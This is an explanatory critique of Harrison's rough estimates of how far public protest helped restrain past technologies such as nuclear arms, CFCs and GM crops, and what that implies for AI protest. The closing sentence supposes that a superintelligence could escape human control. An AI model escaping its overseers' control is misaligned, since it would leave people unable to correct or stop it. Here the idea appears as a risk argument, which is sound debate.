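The low range for nuclear treaties fits the evidence on the INF Treaty. Much of the pressure for the early CFC bans came from shoppers who stopped buying spray cans, which is why the range for those bans may look low. No accident with modified crops preceded the European moratorium. Harrison thinks the cloning of Dolly the sheep and the outbreak of mad cow disease helped turn the public against the crops, though neither event involved them.

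The estimates are rough. Harrison spent only two to five hours on each case and warned that important factors might be missing. Historians who have spent years in archives on some of these decisions still disagree about them. Harrison also disclosed having taken part in AI protests.

A reader also found a mistake in the original method, which subtracted the probability of each outcome without protest from 100%. This assumed that protest had made the outcome certain. If the probability was 40% without protest and 70% with it, the effect was 30 points, but the original formula would have given 60. Harrison then corrected the definition.

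Another reader objected that AI companies could spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying and that governments consider AI unusually important for national competitiveness. Harrison replied that protesters had overcome powerful interests before. For example, a 2010 decision to extend the lives of German reactors was worth about €73 billion in extra profits to energy companies, and the government reversed it a year later. This is fair evidence that wealthy industries can lose, but it does not show that AI companies would be equally easy to defeat.

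The choice of cases is a bigger problem. Harrison looked for technologies that people had restrained and where protest might have helped, so the list cannot show how often protest fails. In most of the cases, people had also used the technology for years before restricting it. They could stop making CFCs after finding the ozone hole, and the ozone layer began to recover. People might not be able to stop a superintelligence once it had escaped their control.
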